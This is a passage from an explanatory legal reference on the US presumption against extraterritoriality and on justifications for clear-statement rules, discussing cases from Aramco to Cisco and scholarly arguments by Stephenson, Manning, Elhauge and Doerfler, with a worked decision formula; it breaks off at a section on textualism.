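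Congress can also reduce punishments retroactively. Under a general federal statute, old penalties continue to apply to old crimes unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress did so in the First Step Act of 2018, which shortened some mandatory sentences even for earlier crimes if a sentence "has not been imposed" by the date of enactment. The Act was clearly retroactive, but in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court divided 5–4 over whether it covered defendants who were sentenced before that date and later had their sentences thrown out. The majority held that the shorter terms applied to them because a canceled sentence no longer counts as imposed.

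## Laws that reach beyond US borders

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Like the presumption against retroactive laws, it concerns something Congress has the power to do but often doesn't address. For example, Congress can regulate how an American company treats its American employees in Saudi Arabia, so a court has to decide only whether it did.

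### An engineer in Saudi Arabia

In 1979, a Houston subsidiary of the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) hired Ali Boureslan, a US citizen born in Lebanon, as a cost engineer. A year later he transferred, at his own request, to Aramco's operations in Saudi Arabia, and the company fired him in 1984. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, alleging that Aramco had harassed and dismissed him because of his race, religion and national origin.

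In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad. The plaintiff, Boureslan, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, pointed out that Title VII covered industries affecting commerce "between a State and any place outside thereof". Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, found their reading plausible but answered that many statutes contain similar boilerplate and that courts had never applied any of them overseas. If a plausible reading could override the presumption against applying statutes abroad, he wrote, "there would be little left of the presumption".

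Boureslan's better argument relied on Title VII's exemption for "the employment of aliens outside any State". Congress would hardly have exempted foreigners working abroad from a law that had no effect there. Aramco replied that Congress had been thinking of American possessions and leased military bases, which are outside any state but under American control. Rehnquist objected that Boureslan's reading would also cover a French company employing an American in France, because the statute did not distinguish between American and foreign employers. He also noted that the EEOC could demand documents only from places within the United States and its possessions. And Title VII had no provision like the one Congress included when it extended the age discrimination law abroad in 1984, which excused employers from complying where that would break local law.

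Without the presumption, the exemption would have made this at least a close case. Justice Thurgood Marshall complained that the majority had hardened an old presumption, and he used the precedents it cited to support his point. Rehnquist had quoted a 1925 decision that a railroad law contained "no words which definitely disclose an intention" to apply abroad. Marshall quoted the rest of the sentence, in which the Court added that the circumstances did not require it to infer such a purpose either. He wrote that the stricter wording in Rehnquist's opinion came from the cases on foreign seamen that Burger had used in *Catholic Bishop*. Marshall saw much less at stake when Congress regulates how American companies treat American citizens.

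Congress overrode the decision eight months later. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended Title VII to US citizens working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies they control, except where compliance would violate local law. But the extension did not apply to earlier conduct, so it did not help Boureslan.

### Florida models and Australian shares

In 1998 National Australia Bank bought HomeSide Lending, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments. In 2001 the bank wrote down HomeSide's value by $450 million and then by another $1.75 billion, and the bank's share price fell. Three Australians who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued in New York. They alleged that HomeSide's executives had manipulated its financial models in Florida and that the bank had known. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits deception "in connection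 with the purchase or sale" of securities but does not mention purchases abroad.

For about forty years, lower courts had handled such cases with a conduct-and-effects test, which the federal appeals court in New York developed. To work out what Congress would have wanted, the court asked whether the fraud took place in the United States or had a substantial effect there. The test became increasingly complicated. For Americans living abroad, it was enough that important acts in the United States had contributed significantly to their losses, but for foreigners abroad, the acts had to cause the losses directly. The court admitted in 1975 that it could not point to any language in the statutes, or even in their legislative history, that compelled these conclusions.

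In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd.* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the conduct-and-effects test. "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices. He thought guessing what Congress would have wanted had produced unpredictable law, whereas under a fixed presumption Congress knows in advance how courts will read its silence. The section of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that regulated brokers trading American companies' securities on foreign exchanges would have been unnecessary if the rest of the Act already applied abroad.

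The investors answered that they wanted only a domestic application of the law, since the deception had happened in Florida. Scalia replied that nearly every case has some connection with the United States, and that the presumption would be "a craven watchdog indeed" if any domestic activity could defeat it. A court must look for the statute's focus, meaning the activity Congress wanted to regulate or the people and interests it wanted to protect. Scalia concluded that section 10(b) focuses on purchases and sales of securities, because it punishes deception only in connection with them. The section therefore applies to securities listed on American exchanges and to other securities bought or sold in the United States. The Australian investors lost because they had bought their securities elsewhere.

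Scalia's contrast with an earlier smuggling case shows how much a statute's focus depends on its wording. The defendants in that case ordered liquor by telephone from a Maryland store to smuggle it into Canada without paying Canadian tax. The wire fraud statute prohibits "any scheme or artifice to defraud" and does not require the fraud to be connected to any particular transaction. The crime was therefore complete once they carried out the scheme in the United States, even though the victim was the Canadian government.

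Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, agreed that the Australians should lose but would have kept the old test. He conceded that Scalia's reading of the text was plausible, but he saw no good reason to abandon the lower courts' approach, which Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission had left alone for decades. The new test is simpler, but it can exclude Americans too. For example, an investor in Chicago who believes a lie told in Chicago and buys shares in Sydney that trade only there has no claim under section 10(b).

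Congress responded within weeks by passing the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's commentary *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, the Act let the government and the Commission, but not private investors, sue over foreign transactions. Congress wrote this as a grant of jurisdiction, although Scalia had just explained that the reach of section 10(b) was not a jurisdictional question. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Congress had still made its meaning clear enough.

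### The two steps

The European Community and many of its member states sued RJR Nabisco, the cigarette manufacturer, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), alleging that it helped launder drug money through cigarette sales. RICO prohibits using a pattern of certain crimes, known as predicates, to run or profit from an enterprise. It also lets anyone "injured in his business or property" by a violation sue for three times their losses.

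Justice Samuel Alito turned Scalia's reasoning into a general method in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If so, the presumption is overcome, and the statute applies within the limits Congress set, regardless of its focus. If not, the court identifies the statute's focus and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus occurred. The statute applies if that conduct occurred in the United States, even if other conduct occurred abroad, but does not apply if the relevant conduct occurred abroad, regardless of what else happened in the United States. A court may start with the focus when that is enough to decide the case.

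All seven participating justices accepted this method and agreed that RICO's prohibitions passed the first step. RICO itself does not mention foreign conduct, but some of its predicates do. The money laundering statute, for instance, expressly covers Americans who act outside the United States. The Court held that by incorporating such laws, Congress had clearly indicated that RICO extends abroad as far as they do.

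The justices divided four to three over RICO's private right to sue. Alito, writing for the majority, required a separate clear indication that this right applied abroad and found none. He then identified its focus as injury to business or property, so a private plaintiff must prove an injury in the United States. The European governments lost because they had given up their claims for domestic injuries. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains that Ginsburg, in dissent, saw the right to sue as incorporating RICO's prohibitions in much the same way as the prohibitions incorporate the predicates. Congress had also borrowed the phrase "business or property" from an antitrust law that courts had already applied to foreign injuries.

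Ginsburg had the better argument about the text, but Alito's result has a practical advantage that the federal government had urged on the Court. Howe (2016), in *Opinion analysis*, notes that the result spares the government foreign policy problems caused by private lawsuits while leaving it free to bring its own RICO cases over foreign conduct.

*RJR Nabisco* also makes it harder to say how strong the presumption is. Eskridge and Frickey used the Aramco decision as their example of a clear-statement rule, but Scalia wrote in *Morrison* that a statute need not say that it applies abroad and that courts may consult context. In *RJR Nabisco*, Alito agreed that an express statement is "not essential" and found a clear indication of foreign reach in RICO's structure. In practice, the Court has often refused to infer foreign reach from general words but has sometimes inferred it from a statute's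 structure. This approach is stricter than a rebuttable presumption but less strict than the immunity rule in *Atascadero*.

### Choosing the focus

*WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018) concerned parts that ION made in the United States for a system that surveys the ocean floor. ION shipped the parts to customers abroad, who assembled them and competed with WesternGeco's patented system. Federal patent law treats exporting such parts as infringement. A jury awarded WesternGeco $93.4 million for profits it had lost on surveys outside the United States.

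ION argued that a statute about damages must focus on the losses, which had occurred abroad. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that it focused on the infringement, which was exporting parts from the United States. WesternGeco could therefore recover the profits it had lost abroad. ION cited *RJR Nabisco*, where a foreign injury had defeated the claim. Thomas answered that injury was part of what a RICO plaintiff had to prove, while the patent provision only measured what an infringer owed. That distinction is reasonable, but if the Court had chosen the losses as the focus, it would have reached the opposite result on the same facts.

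The justices disagreed more sharply about trademarks. Hetronic, an Oklahoma company, makes radio remote controls for construction equipment. Brooke and Mlika (2023) report in *U.S. Supreme Court* that Hetronic's former European distributor, Abitron, began making and selling its own products under the Hetronic brand, and that a jury awarded Hetronic more than $90 million. Most of the sales were in Europe, but some of the products reached American customers.

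In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), all nine justices agreed that the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, did not apply extraterritorially. Hetronic had good reason to expect success at this first step. The Act defines commerce as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", and the Supreme Court had applied it to an American's conduct in Mexico in 1952. In 1991, Rehnquist had contrasted this broad definition with Title VII's boilerplate and treated it as enough for the Act to apply abroad. *Abitron* required clearer language, much as *Atascadero* had raised the standard for statutes written before it.

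At the second step, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Elena Kagan and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the Act focused on protecting consumers from confusion. She would have applied it to foreign sales likely to confuse people in the United States. Alito, writing for the other five justices, held that the conduct relevant to the Act's focus, which he identified as the infringing "use in commerce", had to occur in the United States. He feared that Sotomayor's approach would let American law govern conduct around the world because of its effects at home. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Says Lanham Act Does Not Reach Extraterritorial Infringement* (2023) quotes her reply that the Act requires likely confusion in the United States, "not some abstract and undefined 'effect'".

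Alito took the phrase "conduct relevant to the statute's focus" from his own opinion in *RJR Nabisco*. The Transnational Litigation Blog article, whose author had filed a brief supporting Sotomayor's position, suggests that he deliberately included it there for later use. The earlier cases do not support him well. In *Morrison*, the Court asked where the shares changed hands, and in *RJR Nabisco* it asked where the injury occurred, without looking for the conduct that caused it.

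The practical difference may be smaller than the 5–4 division suggests. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined Alito's opinion, wrote separately that a company can use a trademark in commerce wherever the mark tells buyers who made the goods, not only where someone first attached it. In her view, some goods marked and first sold in Europe could still infringe when they go on sale in the United States. Sotomayor still thought the majority had significantly weakened American trademarks, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Limits Foreign Reach of U.S. Trademark Law* reports that she called on Congress to correct the decision.

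### One heater, two countries

Suppose Congress prohibits anyone from making "a false safety claim in connection with the sale of a household appliance" in interstate or foreign commerce, and lets people injured by a violation sue. An Oregon company puts a false safety label on a heater at its Portland factory. A woman from Seattle buys the heater at the company's shop in Vancouver, Canada, and takes it to her cabin in Washington State, where it catches fire and burns her.

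The reference to foreign commerce does not satisfy the first step, and the same argument failed for Boureslan and the Australian investors. The result therefore depends on the statute's focus. The last column differs only in that the company is Canadian and labels the heater in Vancouver.

| Focus the court chooses | What the court must locate | Oregon company | Canadian company |
|---|---|---|---|
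| The false claim | The labeling | Covered | Not covered |
| The sale | The purchase in Vancouver | Not covered | Not covered |
| The injury, located as in *RJR Nabisco* | The fire in Washington | Covered | Covered |
| The injury, with domestic conduct required as in *Abitron* | The conduct relevant to the injury | Covered if the labeling counts, but not if only the sale does | Not covered |

The phrase "in connection with the sale" resembles the wording of section 10(b), so a court would probably treat the sale as the statute's focus. The buyer would then lose, even though an American company lied in Oregon and an American was hurt in Washington.

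If Congress had added "including a sale in a foreign country", the prohibition would pass the first step, so the court would not need to find its focus. Under *RJR Nabisco*, the court would still consider the right to sue separately. The buyer could probably sue, because her injury was domestic. If the heater had burned her in a Vancouver hotel, the government could still enforce the prohibition, but she might be unable to sue.

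### Friction with other countries

Rehnquist justified the presumption mainly as a way to prevent "unintended clashes" between American and foreign law. This was a real concern in *Morrison*, where Australia, Britain and France filed briefs complaining that American suits would interfere with their own securities regulation. Countries differ on what counts as fraud and what investors must be told.

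The Court applies the presumption against extraterritoriality even where US law would not conflict with foreign law. In 1993, all but one of the justices relied on it in holding that a law against returning refugees to danger did not protect Haitians whom the Coast Guard intercepted on the high seas, where no foreign country's law governs. In *RJR Nabisco*, the plaintiffs were foreign governments that assured the Court their suit respected other nations. Justice Alito replied that his reading would also govern suits by private plaintiffs, who might be less considerate of other nations, and he refused to make the presumption depend on whether the affected country consented.

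Courts could apply the presumption against extraterritoriality only when a statute actually conflicts with foreign law. Congress took a narrower approach in the discrimination laws, which apply abroad except where compliance would violate local law. Scalia would answer that a fixed rule is more predictable than a case-by-case search for conflicts. That was a strong argument against the old conduct-and-effects test, but courts now have to identify a statute's focus, which has brought back some of the uncertainty, as the close votes in *RJR Nabisco* and *Abitron* suggest.

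The other usual justification is that Congress ordinarily has domestic matters in mind. This is plausible for a law on workplace safety but less so for one on money laundering, which often crosses borders. Congress's responses are mixed evidence, since it reversed the Aramco decision but largely accepted *Morrison* for private investors. The Court has also recognized that some laws would make little sense if they stopped at the border. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), it let prosecutors charge Americans with a fraud in Brazil against a shipping company owned by the US government, reasoning that people can commit crimes against the government anywhere. According to Clopton (2011), the decision seemed to create an exception for some prosecutions, and the Court had not revisited it in the decades since.

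### Cisco and the Alien Tort Statute

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the presumption against extraterritoriality bars claims about violations outside the United States. In 2021, it held that a company's general decision-making in the United States does not make a claim domestic.

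Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has suppressed, seemed to have a stronger case because they alleged that Cisco's engineers in San Jose had designed and maintained a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find and torture them. But in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the engineers' work made their claims domestic. Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the Alien Tort Statute lets courts hear cases but not create new rights to sue. She left open only claims like the three that lawyers recognized in 1789, which concern ambassadors, safe passage and piracy. The decision does not alter the two-step test, but it leaves courts little reason to apply it under this statute.

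Lower courts are still considering how far other laws extend. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International Inc* lists a recent ruling in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted copyright law's termination and renewal provisions to apply worldwide. Those provisions let authors or their families recover rights they signed away. A test based on where conduct occurred is poorly suited to such provisions because they concern who owns a copyright.

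One of the Falun Gong plaintiffs had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Barrett held that the Act's silence about aiding and abetting was enough to exclude those who help a torturer. Jackson, joined by Kagan, agreed that "subjects" does not include helpers, but she objected that the majority was creating a "magic words" test. If lower courts apply Barrett's reasoning literally, Congress will have to mention aiding and abetting expressly whenever it wants victims to be able to sue accomplices, even for crimes committed within the United States.

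## What could justify demanding explicit text

A court that demands explicit text will sometimes deny people a protection that Congress probably meant to give them. A general wish for clearer statutes doesn't justify this, because nearly every statute could be clearer and courts demand explicit text only for certain effects. Defenders of clear-statement rules have offered five better reasons, which rest on quite different claims about how Congress and the courts behave.

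### Silence as evidence

On the most modest account, courts that demand explicit text are only estimating what Congress wanted. Legislators rarely want to expose states to damages or penalize past conduct, and when they do, they usually know it is controversial and say so explicitly in the statute. Unclear text therefore suggests that Congress did not intend such a result. *The Price of Public Action* (Stephenson 2008) adds that this inference is strongest when a provision attracted little attention, debate or opposition. A bill that plainly exposed every state to damages would normally have drawn complaints at the hearings.

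A law's silence is stronger evidence that Congress did not want an effect if Congress usually states such effects explicitly when it wants them. Suppose Congress passes 100 disability laws and wants 50 of them to allow suits against states. If its drafters know that courts demand a clear statement, they might write one into 45 of those 50. Congress then wanted suits under only five of the 55 laws without a clear statement, or 9%. If the drafters do not know about the rule, they might write a clear statement into only 15. Congress then wanted suits under 35 of the 85 laws without one, or 41%. A well-known rule therefore makes silence much better evidence, but only about laws that Congress passes after learning of the rule.

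This justification does not easily explain why courts refuse to consider some evidence of intent. A judge who only wanted to know what Congress intended would read the committee reports, but the stricter rules exclude them. Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded in his Aramco dissent that clear-statement rules mostly "shield important values from an insufficiently strong legislative intent to displace them". *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge 2002) likewise starts from the puzzle that many canons run contrary to what legislators probably want. Congress also quickly overrode *Atascadero* and the Aramco decision, which suggests that the rules can produce results it does not want, although it would have had no reason to override decisions it liked.

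### Constitutional values that courts cannot enforce directly

If the rules protect values, judges need some authority for choosing those values, and the usual answer is the Constitution. Some of its principles are hard to turn into a test for striking down laws, as the Court found with federalism in *Garcia*. Ernest Young argued in 2000 that such principles can still matter. As Stephenson quotes him, not every constitutional principle has a "line in the sand" quality, and some make a government action harder to take the more it harms the principle or the weaker the reasons for the action. Requiring explicit text is one way to do this. It also lets the Court avoid a constitutional ruling, which Congress could not undo with an ordinary statute.

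The law professor John Manning challenges the first step of this argument. In *Federalism and the Generality Problem in Constitutional Interpretation* (2009), he argues that the Court has treated federalism as a value separate from any particular clause. Several clauses assume that states will continue to exist, and others give the federal government limited powers. The Court has inferred from these clauses a general purpose of preserving state sovereignty, and has used that purpose to derive rules that appear nowhere in the text, including the clear-statement rule in *Gregory*.

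Manning points out that the Court no longer reads statutes this way. Legislators compromise, so a statute pursues its aims only by certain means and only so far, and a court that extends it to further those aims upsets the bargain. The people who wrote and ratified the Constitution compromised too. In *Clear Statement Rules and the Constitution* (2010), he used this argument against clear-statement rules generally. In his view, the Constitution contains specific compromises, with no free-standing values behind them for judges to protect.

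Manning's objection has force against the *Landgraf* presumption against retroactivity. A defender of the presumption sees the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal punishment as a sign that the Constitution disfavors retroactive laws in general. On Manning's view, the limits of the ban are as much a part of the constitutional bargain as the ban itself. The same objection applies to state immunity, because the Eleventh Amendment mentions only suits by citizens of another state or a foreign country, but the Court extended the protection to suits by a state's own citizens.

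Metzger (2009), in *The Constitutional Legitimacy of Freestanding Federalism*, defended such inferences against Manning. One good reply is that constitutional clauses are often so brief that judges cannot apply them without some idea of their purpose. Another is that a clear-statement rule leaves Congress free to act, so it needs less authority than a ruling that strikes down a law. But the rule still defeats the best reading of a statute that Congress validly passed, and a judge needs some authority for that. If judges lack it, Eskridge and Frickey have reason to call the practice a "backdoor" form of the constitutional activism that most of the justices publicly rejected.

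### Getting Congress to answer

Elhauge defends some canons without relying on constitutional values. He argues that a court unsure of what Congress wants can choose the reading more likely to make Congress respond. That reading may be less likely to match what Congress wants, but if it is wrong, Congress will probably correct it.

Lenity in criminal cases is the clearest example. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that Congress wanted a harsh reading of a criminal statute and a 40% chance that it wanted a lenient one. If the judge wrongly chooses the harsh reading, the mistake hurts convicted criminals, whom legislators seldom hurry to help. Say Congress corrects 5% of such mistakes. The law then stays wrong in 38% of cases. If the judge wrongly chooses the lenient reading, prosecutors will complain to Congress, which might correct 70% of those mistakes. The law then stays wrong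 in only 18% of cases, even though the judge chose the less likely reading.

The argument works only if one side can get Congress's attention much more easily than the other and the court rules against that side. This fits the rules on treaty rights, since tribes have little influence in Congress and the industries and states that want their resources have a great deal. State immunity fits poorly because states have senators, governors and paid lobbyists, so a court that wanted an answer from Congress would let the suit proceed and leave the states to object. Federal immunity is even harder to defend, because the losing party would be the government itself, whose Justice Department can draft a correction. Nagle (1995), in *Waiving Sovereign Immunity in an Age of Clear Statement Rules*, concluded that the rule for federal immunity falls short of the goals that clear-statement rules are supposed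 to serve.

A related hope is that the rules make Congress think harder before it acts. In *Judicial Review and the Legislative Process*, Frickey and Smith are skeptical of courts that try to supervise how legislators deliberate, concluding that Congress can gather the evidence judges ask for but "cannot and will not" deliberate in the way judges assume. They write about constitutional review, but the history of the chemical weapons law suggests the same difficulty with clear-statement rules.

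### Raising the price of a law

Even if nobody deliberates, clear text is harder to produce. Manning called this burden a "clarity tax" in his 2010 article, before Justice Amy Coney Barrett took up the phrase. Stephenson explains where the burden comes from. Staff must work out which words will satisfy the courts, which leaves them less time for other work. Each added provision gives wavering members a chance to demand a favor for their votes and gives opponents something new to attack. Plain words also draw attention to whatever is controversial in the bill.

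Stephenson argues that the added difficulty of passing explicit text can be useful, though most critics see it as a regrettable side effect. Judges often cannot tell how much good a law will do, and the government has every reason to exaggerate. Legislators know more, and their willingness to take on the extra difficulty is better evidence of the law's importance than anything the government's lawyers tell a court.

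One of Stephenson's examples is a bill to regulate internet providers that might also authorize the government to monitor people online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring would do 30 units of harm to privacy, but that legislators care about only 10 of them. They would approve any monitoring power with a benefit above 10. If a clear-statement rule requires another 20 units of effort from them, they will approve only a power with a benefit above 30. They would drop a power with a benefit of 25, which does more harm than good, and keep one with a benefit of 50, and the court would not have to measure either benefit itself.

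Stephenson acknowledges that the conditions for this are demanding. Legislators must undervalue the threatened interest without being hostile to it. The legislatures that passed segregation laws wanted to subordinate Black Americans, so requiring extra effort to pass those laws would have blocked the ones legislators cared little about and let through the worst. The extra effort must also burden legislators more than it burdens the public. In the example, a power worth 35 would still pass, and if the 20 units of effort were a real loss to everyone, the country would end up 15 units worse off.

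The difficulty of enacting explicit text also has little to do with how much harm a law would do. Adding "including an agency of a State" takes the same few words in a trivial law as in a ruinous one, and the political opposition to those words depends on who is organized to fight them. A trade association with a permanent office in Washington can overcome that opposition more easily than people who have never met one another. And a requirement that nobody knew about when Congress voted cannot have kept any law from passing, which is the strongest objection to applying a new clear-statement rule to an old statute, as the Court did in *Dellmuth*.

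### Being surer when more is at stake

Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, offers a justification that does not ask judges to favor any value. He begins with an example from philosophy, in which a man sees a long line at the bank on a Friday and remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on his deposit, he can reasonably say that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow, and drive home. But if an important check will bounce unless he makes the deposit before Monday, he should admit, on the same evidence, that he doesn't know, and join the line.

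Doerfler argues that a judge who calls a statute clear is claiming to know what it means. The judge needs more evidence for that claim when a mistake would have serious consequences, so it is reasonable to find fewer statutes clear in important cases, though judges may not invent doubt. Doerfler thinks the majority in *Bond*, the chemical weapons case, was right to want more certainty than usual but made little effort to explain why the statute's precise definitions left the matter open.

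The weak point is his claim about how people ordinarily use words like "know" and "clear". Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested it with surveys and found that people did not judge a text to be less clear when the stakes rose. They also reviewed earlier studies of the bank example, the largest of which covered more than 3,500 people in 16 countries. In most of those countries, the stakes did not significantly affect whether people thought the man knew the bank would be open, and in the rest the difference was about 10%.

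Some studies find a larger effect, but they may be measuring something other than judgments about knowledge. In one that Tobia and colleagues discuss, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou asked people to imagine telling a classmate that they knew their joint paper contained no typos. After irrelevant news about the classmate's taste in music, 94% would stand by the claim, compared with 76% after learning that her scholarship depended on the grade and 42% after learning that she had always found typos in their proofread work. Tobia and colleagues suggest that the people who backed down over the scholarship may have been thinking about whether to check the paper again rather than whether they knew.

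If so, the surveys undermine Doerfler's account of clarity but not his practical advice. It makes sense to check again when a scholarship is at stake, whatever the word "know" means. Similarly, a court could admit that a statute is probably clear and still want more certainty before acting on it. But the court would then have to say that it was choosing the safer course, which is less comfortable for a judge who claims only to be reading the text.

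The safer course is also harder to identify in a lawsuit than at a bank. The man at the bank loses only a few minutes by joining the line, but Douglas Scanlon lost his whole claim when the Court refused to let him sue. Doerfler discusses a bomb squad that has time to search only one of two buildings. Choosing the wrong building would be equally terrible either way, so the squad should search the one where the bomb is more likely to be. By the same reasoning, high stakes favor a clear-statement rule only if one mistake is worse than the other.

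### A simple decision rule

One formula can combine Doerfler's concern with the harm mistakes cause and Elhauge's concern with who will correct them. The formula is a reconstruction. No court uses it, and none of the scholars above states it in this form. Elhauge (2002) reasons similarly in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, where he recommends the default that minimizes expected dissatisfaction among those whose preferences Congress could enact.

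Let *p* be the chance that Congress wanted the disputed effect. If Congress wanted it and the court withholds it, the loss is *W*. If Congress did not want it and the court applies it, the loss is *A*. Let *w* be the chance that Congress corrects a wrongful withholding, and *a* the chance that it corrects a wrongful application. The court should withhold the effect if

*p*(1 − *w*)*W* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*A*

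The left side is the expected loss from withholding the effect, and the right side is the expected loss from applying it. The result can change while the text stays the same, as with the invented laboratory law at the start of this reference, which careful readers were 65% confident covered state agencies.

| Situation | *p* | *W* | *A* | *w* | *a* | Loss from withholding | Loss from applying | Better choice |
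|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Equal losses, no correction | 0.65 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.50 | 3.50 | Apply |
| Congress readily restores an effect but rarely removes one | 0.65 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.60 | 3.15 | Withhold |
| Wrongful application is three times as harmful | 0.65 | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.20 | 8.40 | Withhold |
| Congress rarely corrects either mistake | 0.65 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.85 | 3.15 | Apply |
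| Harmful, but Congress almost certainly wanted it | 0.95 | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.60 | 1.20 | Apply |

In the second and third rows, the court does better not to make the health department pay, even though Congress probably wanted it to. In the second row, this holds even if the two possible errors are equally harmful. Not requiring payment is the better choice until the court is about 69% sure that Congress wanted the department to pay in the second row, and 75% sure in the third.

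The last row is a problem for the super-strong rules, which can defeat even a near-certain reading. If Congress is equally likely to correct either mistake, a court that is 95% sure of the reading should withhold the effect only if wrongly applying it would be more than 19 times as harmful as wrongly withholding it. That's hard to believe about an ordinary claim for damages against a state agency. A defender could answer, as Scalia did in *Morrison*, that a fixed rule is more predictable, but predictability helps only with statutes Congress writes after it knows the rule.

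The reasons for demanding clear text affect different parts of the formula. Silence lowers *p*, and constitutional values raise *A*. Elhauge's argument depends on a gap between *w* and *a*, and Doerfler's depends on *A* being larger than *W*. The clarity tax works more slowly, by changing which laws Congress passes until explicit words show how strongly Congress wanted an effect.

The formula still requires judgment. Someone has to decide how bad it is to make a state pay money that Congress never meant it to owe, and judges who care more about state budgets will choose a larger *A*. The formula also treats a corrected mistake as harmless, although the correction in the Aramco case came too late to help Ali Boureslan. And *p* has no clear meaning when Congress had no particular intention, as with the legislators in *Landgraf* who agreed to leave their disagreement unresolved.

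### Which reason fits which rule

The presumption against retroactive laws perhaps has the best support. Congress seldom intends a law to apply retroactively, so *p* is usually low. People who relied on the old law cannot change what they did, so later correction does little to help them. Because these reasons don't depend on a constitutional value, Manning's objection doesn't defeat the presumption.

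The case for requiring explicit text is nearly as strong with treaty rights, for the reason Elhauge gives. If a court wrongly holds that a statute ended a tribe's right to hunt, the tribe has little hope of persuading Congress to restore it.

For laws that reach abroad, the strength of the argument from silence depends on the law's subject, and the Constitution adds little support for requiring explicit text. Friction with another country may be hard to repair, which raises *A*, but only for laws likely to cause it.

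The clear-statement rule for conditions on federal money rests on fairness to a state that has accepted the terms, a reason outside the usual five. In the formula, the unfairness of a hidden condition raises *A*. But fairness requires only notice, from any source, so it gives little support to *Medina*'s requirement of statutory text.

Avoidance and the *Gregory* rule against intruding on state government both depend on the argument from constitutional values, so Manning's objection applies most strongly to them. Avoidance is easier to defend, because a court that reads a statute narrowly to protect speech or personal liberty can usually name the constitutional clause it has in mind. The *Gregory* rule rests on the more general idea of a federal balance. Doerfler's argument lends some support to the rule's narrow version, which concerns who may hold a state's highest offices, because a federal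 mistake about how a state governs itself could do unusual damage.

The strictness of a clear-statement rule is a poor guide to how good the reasons for it are. Prison is a serious harm and convicted people have little influence in Congress, so both Doerfler's and Elhauge's arguments would make lenity one of the strictest rules, but courts usually treat it as a tie-breaker. Doerfler concludes that if criminal cases really are high-stakes, judges should apply lenity much more aggressively. The rule protecting state treasuries has sometimes been among the strictest, although states are better able than almost anyone to protect themselves politically.

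### When Congress cannot readily respond

Much of this defense assumes that Congress can respond to the Court's decisions. Eskridge and Frickey describe two decisions that show how unevenly it does so. In 1989 the Supreme Court limited the money that victims of racial discrimination at work could recover, although 66 senators and 118 representatives had signed a brief supporting the employee. Congress overrode that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but left it unclear whether the change covered earlier conduct. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), the Court held that it did not, and Congress let the ruling stand. Eskridge and Frickey think neither Congress nor the president wanted to reopen the subject after the exhausting fight over the 1991 law.

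When Congress leaves a decision alone, it may agree with the Court, or it may be too tired, divided or busy to respond. McGarity (2025), in *When Canons Can Corrupt*, sees a "vanishingly small likelihood" that Congress will supply the missing authority after an agency loses. If he is right, rules that require agencies to show clear authority from Congress mostly work as prohibitions. Young's defense would also fail in that case, because it depends on the rules being possible to overcome.

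Withholding an effect can still be the right choice when Congress is inactive, because an inactive Congress also leaves wrongful applications in place. In the table's second row, withholding is better only because Congress restores an effect more readily than it removes one. When Congress rarely does either, as in the fourth row, the court should adopt the more likely reading. But in the third row, where Congress corrects only a fifth of mistakes of either kind, withholding is still better because wrongful application does so much more harm. A court that doesn't expect Congress to correct mistakes therefore has a reason to reserve its clear-statement rules for effects that are unusually harmful and hard to undo.

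A court also has a reason to be less strict about what counts as clear if Congress will probably never revise the wording, because ignoring a committee report that settles the question then does more harm. The court could also hold each statute to the standard of clarity that judges applied when Congress passed it, which would probably have saved the family's claim in *Dellmuth*.

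## Whether textualist judges can use these rules

Textualists hold that the enacted words are the law, but a clear-statement rule can make a judge reject the reading that seems best and adopt a weaker one. Eidelson and Stephenson recount that Justice Antonin Scalia, a leading textualist, called substantive canons "dice-loading rules" and wrote that they cause "a lot of trouble" for an honest textualist. He also asked where courts get the authority to decide that laws mean less or more than they fairly say. He still used the canons, for instance in *Morrison*.

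Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor, examined the problem in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010). Faithful agency is the idea that courts must carry out the legislature's instructions rather than their own policy. Barrett wrote that a judge applying a substantive canon exchanges the best interpretation of a statute for "a merely bearable one". She tentatively answered that judges are also faithful agents of the Constitution, so a canon that protects a constitutional value might justify a second-best reading if the text can plausibly bear it. That limit is hard to reconcile with the super-strong rules, which can defeat a reading that is almost certain.

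### The case that the two are incompatible

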